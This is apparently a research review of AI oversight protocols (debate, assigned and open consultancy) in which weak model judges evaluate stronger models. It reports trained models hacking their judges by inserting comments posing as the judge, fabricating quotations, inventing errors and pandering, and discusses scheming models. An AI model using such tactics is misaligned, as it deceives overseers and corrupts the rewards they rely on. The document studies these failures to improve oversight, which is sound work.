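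The judge's accuracy in consultancy stayed flat rather than falling as Khan and colleagues found, but the judge came to believe the consultant more often. Accuracy averaged 68%. If it stayed there throughout training, the formulas above imply that the judge believed 54% of right consultants and 18% of wrong ones at the start, and 68% and 32% at the end. Training would then have nearly doubled the share of wrong consultants the judge believed, while an equal percentage-point gain for right ones kept overall accuracy level. This would make the judge worse for a developer who rewards a model whenever it convinces the judge.

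The two studies' results probably differ partly because of the judges. Khan and colleagues' judge deferred to the consultants, who came close to the win rate at which its accuracy has to collapse. The Llama consultant faced a sceptical judge and won only half of its sessions, so its win rate did not cap the judge's accuracy.

The models also learned different things. After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant used 70% fewer quotes, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultant therefore seems to have learned some tricks specific to the judge it was trained with.

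Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from letting the judge see both sides. Averaging the judge's verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, gave 72% accuracy. Double consultancy, where the judge sees both cases at once, gave 75%, and debate gave 77%.

### A model that learned to impersonate its judge

The Llama model was small and had to defend whichever answer it was assigned. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), describes much heavier training of a stronger model that chose its own answers. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the score.

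Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems by itself and did not change during training. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. This setup is close to what Roger calls open consultancy, with a consultant trained to convince, but the judge asks no questions. It also tests a capability gap, since the judge could see the whole problem.

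Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The model had started inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

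These tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics. The model scored much better on its training problems than on new ones when an answer key supplied the reward, but the gap was much smaller when the judge supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is more specific to the problem, whereas a judge has the same weak spots on every question, so a consultant that has found one can use it on topics it never practised.

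In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and received one minus the solver's reward. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the answer key achieved 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but the researchers consider the lack of a later collapse more important, because a developer without an answer key can't know when to stop training.

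The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won on almost all problems. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and restricting its replies to under 50 words, even the short critiques became dishonest. The critic made up quotations, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

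Helping the judge was harder to learn than persuading it. In a further experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, so the difficulty was evidently in getting the judge to agree, not in recognising which solutions were right.

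These results come from three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the answer key, all on problems with checkable answers. They do not show whether a judge that asked questions would have detected the impersonation.

### Conversation, persuasion and accuracy

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, but researchers can still check the facts a model cites while arguing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which almost 77,000 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

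Conversation persuaded more than a static message. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the text moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. The paper reports these gains as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, so people read far more material than in a 200-word text. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the extra persuasion came from the model replying to people and how much came from telling them more.

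The quantity of material mattered a great deal. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompting strategies, which included storytelling, moral appeals and a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

About 81% of all claims were accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% under the facts-and-evidence prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method very similar to best-of-N, in which a separate model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at every turn. With two open Llama models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for the leading commercial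 models.

The false claims were probably a by-product of optimising for persuasion, which seems to make a model assert more things and so get more of them wrong. When told to use fabricated information, the larger Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A consultant could therefore mislead a judge even if nothing in its training favoured lying.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models against people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

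Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up. The opinion shifts faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a judge who must give a verdict at the end of the session.

These participants were chatting about politics, had not been asked to work out which side was right, and had no quote checker. A judge in consultancy is more suspicious and better equipped. But the word limits in the reading experiments kept consultants from using the method that worked best here. A consultant with no word limit might have lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy below 54%, since that model tends to favour long arguments.

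### Consultants that lie badly

Khan and colleagues used consultants from companies that train their models to be honest, so the consultants often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced the problem by using the most tempting wrong answers, for which a long story usually offers some supporting quotes. On exam questions without a hidden text, the models often gave up or pointed out the errors they had just introduced. One minor rewording of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

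When a consultant concedes, the judge learns the answer. Khan and colleagues note that if a model conceded every time it was wrong, accuracy would be 100% but the protocol would still be useless. The reported accuracies for consultancy therefore probably overstate how accurate a judge could be against a capable liar.

The effect on the trend is less clear. Best-of-N discards half-hearted arguments, so it helps a consultant that is reluctant to lie more than one that already lies well. Some of the drop in judge accuracy may come from filtering out the effects of this reluctance. With a consultant that already lied well, judge accuracy might start lower and fall less as N rose. Debate benefits from the same reluctance, because debaters concede too, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. We can't infer from these data how the 22-point gap between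 debate and consultancy would change with such models.

Instructing a model to deceive is not a good substitute for optimising it to persuade. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a consultant that its answer is wrong, since this makes it more likely to concede. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong final answers. At first it did, though it sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning the instruction. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because this was an easier way to convince the judge. When they also told the critic to mislead and paired it with the weakened judge, the critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this because the judge kept believing the critic.

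## How accurate are weak language-model judges across different kinds of task?

Most experiments so far have tested judges that lacked information the stronger model had. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared assigned consultancy, debate and direct answering on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task. In six of these tasks, the judge had the same information as the stronger model.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

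### What the judges had to decide

Every question came with one right answer and one wrong answer. Three of the tasks created an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. QuALITY used the long stories from the earlier experiments, and BoolQ used Wikipedia articles with yes-or-no questions about them. The third task used GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and hid an expert's explanation of the right answer.

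In five tasks, the judge had the same information as the consultant, so any gap between them was a gap in capability. These tasks included MMLU exam questions, the GPQA questions without the explanations, and TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. For school mathematics problems, the judge saw two short computer programs and had to pick the one that calculated the right number. In PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, it had to choose between two chains of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong chain by swapping "is" with "is not" in the right one.

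The ninth task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images that both sides could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the four judges that could read images, so on this task the judge and the consultant were the same model.

Each question went through consultancy twice, once with the consultant assigned the right answer and once with the wrong one. The consultant made three speeches of up to 150 words, and the judge asked a question after each of the first two. The consultant was instructed to pay attention to these questions but to remember that winning was the main objective, "not absolute honesty". The judge then gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

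### Where consultancy did worse than leaving the judge alone

Stronger judges were generally more accurate. Gemma 7B was the least accurate, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate. The table shows which protocols performed best on the eight tasks without images.

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better than direct answering | Direct answering beat debate; debate beat consultancy |
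| GPT-3.5 | Debate beat direct answering and consultancy | Debate beat direct answering (p = 0.037) and consultancy |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate beat direct answering and consultancy | No significant difference between debate and direct answering (p = 0.1); debate beat consultancy |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate beat direct answering and consultancy | Direct answering beat debate; debate beat consultancy |

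On the tasks without a hidden text, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after judging a debate than when they answered alone, and even less accurate after questioning a consultant.

Kenton and colleagues also describe consultancy as significantly worse than both other protocols on the image questions, though in an appendix they are more cautious about the gap between consultancy and debate. With only 128 questions, the margin of error for a judge with 75% accuracy is about seven or eight percentage points either way, so this task alone provides limited evidence.

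The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges are less clear. On tasks without a hidden text, debate gave them little or no advantage over direct answering, and consultancy did worse than debate, so any benefit from consultancy must have been even smaller. Even on the hidden-text tasks, the researchers claim in their written findings that only debate improved on direct answering.

It may seem odd that a conversation with a model at least as capable could make a judge worse. The reason is that half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Let $d$ be the judge's accuracy when answering alone and, as before, let $r$ and $w$ be the shares of right and wrong consultants it believes. Consultancy beats direct answering only if

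$$r - d > d - (1 - w)$$

A judge gains accuracy from consultants who argue for the right answer and loses it to those who argue for a wrong one. A judge that starts at 50% can gain or lose up to 50 points, while one that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 but lose up to 80. Suppose the judge that starts at 80% is right 95% of the time with a right consultant and 55% of the time with a wrong one. If the two kinds of consultant are equally common, its average is 75%, five points lower than without a consultant, even though it rejected more than half of the wrong consultants.

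This also makes assigned consultancy easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They say strong evidence for debate would be a clear improvement over direct answering on the tasks without a hidden text, but they did not find one.

Two details of the set-up could have favoured debate further. Every speaker here had 150 words per turn, so the judge read up to 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. Michael, Khan and their colleagues instead let a lone consultant write twice as much as each debater. Gemini 1.5 Pro also picked the most persuasive of four versions of each debater's speech (best-of-4 sampling).

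Debate's lead doesn't seem to come from having debaters write several versions of each speech or from running several rounds. Judges were about as accurate when debaters wrote only one version, and cutting both protocols from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

### Why a hidden text makes questioning look better

One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. In a debate that the researchers published, both sides quoted the hidden article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One debater claimed that the cystic duct was therefore part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. A judge can use the quoted statement to reject this claim with little help from the other debater.

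A quoted sentence helps the judge whether or not the judge asked for it. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did better with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments.

The GPQA task also favors honest consultants because the hidden text explains the right answer. A consultant assigned the wrong answer has to build its case from an explanation of why the other answer is correct. In BoolQ, by contrast, hiding the article deprives the judge of less information, because models have probably already learned many of the facts in Wikipedia.

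The quote checker is another advantage that an overseer might not have. Kenton and colleagues doubt that such a tool is realistic for the gap they expect between people and much more capable AI.

When the judge can see everything, the consultant can help by spotting something the judge overlooked, contributing background knowledge or reasoning better. The judge must then recognise that the help is sound. This is a harder test of questioning, and a more relevant one for an overseer who has the whole solution but can't tell whether it works.

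Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, 12 from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge didn't use the objection. Asking for objections is unlikely to help a judge much if it can't use a correct one when given it.

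The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater could interpret in its own favour. In two others, the dishonest debater steered the judge's attention to only part of the question.

Questions can still expose a weak case when there is no hidden text. In one consultancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player, and for a source. The consultant responded with a vaguer claim, that a program called Handtalk had beaten a professional in the 1990s. When the judge pressed it again, it said that records from the period were hard to find. The judge cited this evasion as its reason for choosing the other answer, 2016.

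The judge's questions were good, but it could well have picked the right answer without asking them. The judge was the same model as the consultant, and the consultant's opening speech had already mentioned that the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Rounds, worked examples, reasoning and answer order

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the judge's questions directly when they compared one round of consultancy with three. With one round, the consultant speaks once and the judge decides without asking anything. With three, the judge asks two questions and reads two replies. They found no significant difference in accuracy.

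Khan and colleagues, using stories the judges could not read, had found that extra rounds made judges more accurate in consultancy but not in debate. The 2024 study might not have detected a difference of a couple of points. Average accuracy could also stay steady while the win rate rises, as happened with Arnesen and colleagues' trained consultant.

The judges may also have asked poor questions. Their instructions were to ask "an impactful question", with no advice on how to find one. On the tasks without a hidden text, the instructions still included a warning not to trust unverified quotes, although the consultant had no text to quote from. This warning could have led judges to ask for evidence that did not exist.

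Showing the judge six worked examples first brought no significant improvement. With the examples, Gemma 7B stopped giving usable answers on debates in three of the tasks, apparently because the prompt was too long for it.

Surprisingly, asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict usually made no significant difference to their accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that produces its own reasoning relies less on the stronger model's reasoning, which may be better.

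That explanation fits debate, where one debater always defends the right answer. It fits assigned consultancy less well, because ignoring the consultant should help whenever the consultant is wrong. Researchers could test it by counting how often judges side with the consultant with and without written reasoning. If the explanation is right, written reasoning should make judges agree less often with consultants, whether the consultants are right or wrong.

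The finding may not apply to newer judges, since none of these four was trained in long reasoning, as later models were. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments, a judge without its hidden reasoning and longer replies allowed dishonest critiques. This suggests that a judge with room to think is harder to fool, although that judge had lost both at the same time.

The order of the answers affected individual verdicts more than average accuracy. Judges often favoured the answer in one position, either first or second, and this bias was stronger in debate than in the other protocols. Khan and colleagues had recommended running every debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the amount of judging. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order gives the same average accuracy, with slightly more random variation.

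When Khan and colleagues used only one order, they always put the right answer first, so a judge that preferred first answers would have looked more accurate than it was. Random order removes this distortion but not the judge's bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would then be right only half the time.

### How much the judge's strength matters

Debate did not help Gemma 7B, even when the debaters could quote a text it had not seen. Kenton and colleagues think the model was too weak to benefit much from any of the protocols. It used the text better when given all of it, so it probably had trouble following an argument between two sides.

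On tasks without hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro knew as much as the consultant and could reason just as well, so its results there reveal little about supervising a stronger model. They do show that hearing arguments can make a capable judge less accurate. On the hidden-text tasks, it lacked information that the consultant had, and debate improved its accuracy.

This leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the two judges that were weaker than the consultant but strong enough to follow it, so the study's evidence about capability gaps comes mainly from their results. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, but the p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because the researchers made the same comparison for four judges. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

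The judges' training may have held them back. People mostly use models to answer questions, and developers choose training methods partly by how well models do on question-answering tests. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is much less common in their training, and they suggest training judges for it. Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates, which made it more accurate, although only on questions about stories it couldn't read.

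These models are several generations old, so a judge's failure to follow an argument in 2024 is weak evidence of what current judges can do. Results from newer pairs suggest that a judge has to reach a certain strength before debate helps it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested five pairs on code and logic problems with no hidden text. They report that debate clearly beat a one-sided defence for the three most capable pairs, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and made almost no difference for the other two.

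## Should the consultant choose the answer it defends?

In assigned consultancy, the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. A capable model that chooses its own answer may be wrong on only one question in six, so assigned consultancy tests the judge at an error rate that an overseer will rarely face. Critics call it an unfair baseline, and some want the consultant to choose which answer to defend.

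Let $p$ be the chance that a consultant picks the right answer when it is free to choose. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right, and $b$ its accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Then

$$\text{assigned} = \frac{a+b}{2} \qquad \text{open} = pa + (1-p)b \qquad \text{always agreeing} = p$$

Suppose the consultant chooses the correct answer with probability $p$ = 0.84, and the judge is right with probability $a$ = 0.9 when the consultant defends the correct answer and $b$ = 0.3 when it defends a wrong one. The judge scores 60% in assigned consultancy, where the consultant defends the correct answer half the time, and 80.4% in open consultancy, where it chooses. The judge is no better in open consultancy, so the extra 20.4 points come entirely from the consultant defending the correct answer more often. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 84% in open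 consultancy.

The two tests can even rank judges in opposite orders, as these invented examples show:

| Judge | $a$ | $b$ | Assigned | Open, $p$ = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| The judge above | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80.4% |
| Equally good at both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rarely objects, usually with reason | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 87.8% |

The judge with the best assigned score has the worst open score, and only the last judge improves on plain deference.

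### What questioning has to achieve

Questioning beats deference when $pa + (1-p)b > p$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,(1-a)$$

The left side is the share of questions on which the judge rejects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share on which it rejects a right one. Over 100 questions, the judge with $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.3 rejects 4.8 of the consultant's 16 wrong answers and 8.4 of its 84 right ones. The inequality holds only if more than half of the judge's rejections are correct, and here only 36% are.

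Judges find it harder to improve on simply accepting every answer as consultants get better. If the consultant is right 95% of the time, even a judge who catches every mistake does worse than one who accepts every answer once it rejects more than about 5% of the right ones. At 99%, the limit is about 1%. A judge who is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be right more often than the consultant, which is hard for a weak judge. Its best chance is to accept nearly every answer and object only when it has clear evidence.

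Deference is risky because an overseer may not know $p$, which the formula takes as given. The judge in the worked case beats deference whenever the consultant is right less than 75% of the time. If a model became less accurate or started to deceive, that judge would still provide some protection, unlike a judge who always agreed.

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the half of participants who only talked with GPT-3.5 scored 69%, significantly below the 75% the model scored alone. They must therefore have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its mistakes. The other half, who had also read a model-written argument for each answer, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

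Knowing that the consultant is usually right can also bias the judge, and assigned consultancy cannot reveal this bias. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers answers written by GPT-4 and told them that these were correct most of the time, but not always. The participants could not question the model, but spent about 20 minutes per question checking its answer online. Their final answers were correct 73% to 74% of the time, while GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Their confidence in its answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. One participant who could not resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

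### Roger's case for letting the consultant choose

Roger's proposal in *Open consultancy* doesn't require the judge to do better than deferring to the model, because it uses the judge only during training. The model picks a side and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge then assigns to that side. After training, the overseer accepts the side the model picks as the answer.

This sounds reckless if the model may be scheming, which means behaving well in training while pursuing aims of its own. Roger's argument is that the reward can force even a scheming model to tell the truth. Let $c_c$ be how convincing the judge finds the best argument for the correct answer, and $c_i$ how convincing it finds the best argument for the incorrect one. A model trained to convince will choose the correct answer if

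$$c_c > c_i$$

Suppose the judge would assign the correct answer a 70% probability after hearing the best case for it, and the incorrect answer 60% after hearing the best case for the incorrect one. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts anything above 50% accepts whichever answer is defended, and is right half the time. A cut-off of 65% would work better, but the judge has no way of knowing that. A consultant that chooses its own side compares the two cases itself, and gets more reward for defending the correct answer.

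If the two arguments are equally convincing, a scheming consultant can pick the wrong answer without penalty, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the judge had no useful signal on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He offers three toy models in which letting the consultant choose beats other methods:

- **A noisy judge.** The right answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies a great deal. If the right side's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, a debate between two such arguments favours it only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the side with the higher average, which is the right one.
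- **A judge with an unknown weakness.** The judge understands only Spanish, and few of the available quotes are in Spanish. It is certain of the right answer when it can read the quote and otherwise stays at 50%. Debate is therefore little better than chance. The consultant doesn't know about the language problem, so it always defends the right answer in case the judge can read the evidence.
- **A consultant that needs to work out the answer.** A mathematical claim can be settled only by a long calculation. An assigned consultant has reason to avoid the calculation, which may refute the answer it has to defend. An open consultant can calculate first and choose afterwards.

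In the first two, the correct answer has an advantage on average, and the consultant knows which one it is. The noisy-judge model also assumes that seeing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is.

Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the hidden-story questions if researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning. He put the chance at 50% for very hard science questions, with a consultant that reasons before choosing which answer to defend.

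### Is the truth more convincing?

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 persuasion experiments, disputed the premise, arguing that how convincing a judge finds an argument depends on the protocol. In debate, the probabilities for the two answers must add up to 100%, so the judge has to compare them. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side and may find either case believable, as in his example of the square root of 3. Nothing in that protocol makes $c_c$ larger than $c_i$.

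Letting the consultant choose its answer is worse than assigning one when the wrong answer is easier to defend. A consultant trained to convince would pick the wrong answer every time, whereas one assigned its answer would defend the right one in half the sessions. Khan expected this to matter most when the judge lacks expertise, and less when the judge mainly lacks the time to check.

Roger conceded that, with very capable models, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate because it matters how arguments interact. He maintained that experiments would have to show when this starts to happen.

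A researcher on the earlier consultancy experiments also replied, defending the even split as a way to measure how much the judge learns. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room for one protocol to outperform another. The researcher never intended anyone to answer real questions with a consultant that is wrong half the time. Roger accepted assigned consultancy for measurement, as a "debugging baseline".

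Roger's own proposal also depends on assigning the consultant's side. A judge trained on consultants that choose their own side could learn to trust them completely. Every answer would then earn full reward, so training could no longer improve the consultant. Roger therefore recommends training the judge on sessions with assigned sides and known answers, and telling it to ignore the consultant's choice when the consultant has picked its own side. A judge that follows this instruction is somewhat less accurate, because it disregards a good reason to believe the consultant, but its reward remains informative.

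The evidence is mixed on whether consultants are more convincing when they defend the right answer. Roger noted that judges in Khan's experiments believed right consultants more often than wrong ones even after heavy selection for persuasiveness, although the gap in win rates narrowed. He expected the gap to widen if researchers measured it in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge believes the consultant. For example, if the win rate rises from 90% to 99% for right consultants and from 80% to 97% for wrong ones, the gap shrinks in percentage points but widens in log odds.

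Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment on mathematics problems is a closer test, because the model chose its own answers and the judge's approval was its reward. Accuracy eventually fell while approval kept rising. Roger had already listed this kind of failure, noting that open consultancy stops working when a model can argue for wrong answers as effectively as for right ones.

A consultant may also choose the side the judge seems likely to favor. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and opinion questions. They then described a judge who leaned the other way and asked each model to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side, in consultancy as well as debate, but they were more persuasive when they defended the side they had first taken.

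The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lacked the leaning that the models were told it had, and it was instructed to stay objective, so the experiment can't show whether pandering would have worked on a biased judge. The questions also had no right answers. The experiment does suggest that a model doesn't always choose the side it believes.

### What happened when consultants chose

Kenton and colleagues got their open-consultancy results by reusing the assigned sessions in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was defending its own choice. The model picked the right answer on 88% of questions with a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions with images.

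Judges were very accurate when the consultant had picked the right answer and inaccurate when it had picked the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the judge was equally convinced in both cases, or $a = 1 - b$ in the notation above. Such a judge's agreement is no evidence that the consultant is right, and the judge rejects more right answers than wrong ones whenever the consultant is right more than half the time.

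Judges also did worse against consultants that had chosen a wrong answer than against consultants assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong are harder than average, while random assignment produces wrong answers on easy questions too. The judge's own knowledge helps less on the questions the consultant gets wrong, so the simple formula for open accuracy is too optimistic if $b$ comes from assigned sessions.

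When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Overall accuracy was not always higher with an opponent. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy scored higher because the consultant was usually right and the judge usually agreed.

The first published version of these results understated weak judges' accuracy. Roger pointed out that the judges would have scored higher by always trusting the consultant. The researchers checked their code and found that they had selected sessions using the answer the weak judge would have given instead of the consultant's answer. After they fixed this, the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly that of Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly. Judges would get that score by always trusting the consultant, so their questions had added little or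 nothing.

The two sides of the exchange also wanted different things from the protocol. Roger regards open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so he was not surprised that it failed to catch sincere mistakes. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know what feedback a model would get in training, so they counted the judge's verdict as the outcome.

Roger also described an experiment that would test his proposal more directly. Researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and see whether it learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. A stricter version would add a tiny reward for bad answers. If the consultant still defended the truth, the judge's approval would be rewarding honesty enough to outweigh that small incentive to deceive.

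### Rewarding the consultant's mistakes

The judge's verdicts become more dangerous when they are used as training rewards. In the worked case, the judge approves 70% of the consultant's wrong answers. It would approve right answers 90% of the time, but a consultant that sincerely believes a wrong answer has little reason to try the right one, so training reinforces the mistake. If the judge approved both equally often, trying the right answer would not even earn a higher reward.

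*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect with human evaluators. In one question-answering experiment, training on a task-specific reward raised human approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in that experiment and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. In both cases, people became more likely to accept wrong outputs.

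Later work used a language model as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to answer school mathematics problems, rewarding it when it judged its own answers correct. Its accuracy was low because the answer format prevented it from reasoning before answering. During training, the share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved slightly and the inflated approval did not appear.

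The judge's approval rate can exceed the consultant's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the largest possible gap shrinks as the consultant improves. In a single run with a reasoning model that started at 84% accuracy, approval exceeded accuracy by 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Zhou's results cover only approval of a stated answer by a judge that asked no questions, so they don't show whether questioning would have reduced the errors.

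Making the judge stricter raises $b$ but usually lowers $a$. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured the effect on the trained model. As the researchers made one judge stricter, wrong answers from a Qwen model fell from 31% to 2%, but the model also refused to answer more questions. That trade-off might be acceptable to an overseer who mainly fears false claims but not to one who needs answers.

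Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline with newer models, whose solutions were correct between 60% and 74% of the time. Hearing the model defend its solution made judges more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was correct. On visual logic puzzles, the explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to accept more incorrect ones. A critic reduced acceptance of incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five model pairs and had little effect on how often judges rejected correct ones.

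Elasky and colleagues scored the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and gave both equal weight, because a judge could do well on plain accuracy by always agreeing.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a model gains by defending the truth, instead of how often the judge is right. Their agent score difference, $\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$, is positive when the judge believes a model more when it defends the truth. This is the same condition as Roger's $c_c > c_i$, so the measure tests his premise directly, without assuming which side the model would choose.

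In their small test on school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini judged stronger models, some of which had a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong answers. For the reported results, they replaced the logarithms with a formula that avoids infinite values and simplifies to

$$2\,(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$$

The highest possible score is 2, and zero means that honesty brings no advantage.

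| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For direct answering, the score measures how much a model would gain by agreeing with what the judge already believed. By the formula, the judge's belief in honest consultants was only about 14 to 18 percentage points higher than its belief in dishonest ones. Consultants were persuasive whichever side they defended. The truth had a larger advantage in debate when the models were more persuasive, but consultancy showed no consistent trend.

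This version of the measure is closer to assigned consultancy than the dispute suggests. If $a$ is the average probability that the judge gives to the correct answer when the consultant is honest, and $b$ is the average when it is dishonest, the score equals $2(a+b-1)$, which is assigned accuracy rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 2. Testing with an even split of consultants defending right and wrong answers is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the judge's approval rewards honesty, though it predicts accuracy in use poorly.

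Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame the low consultancy scores on the conversation, which they say lets the consultant manipulate the judge. Their experiment cannot isolate that effect, because the models also had different instructions. They told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that their arguments did not have to be correct. The prompt for a single argument did not include that permission to be incorrect. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also assigned the correct answer a probability of about 81% on average before hearing any arguments, so a consultant had more room to mislead it than to help.

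An average score can also hide questions on which the false answer is more convincing. On those questions, training a consultant to choose the more convincing side would teach it to defend the false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases too, since a single harmful answer may cause a disaster.

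## Do weak models respond to questioning and argument as human judges do?

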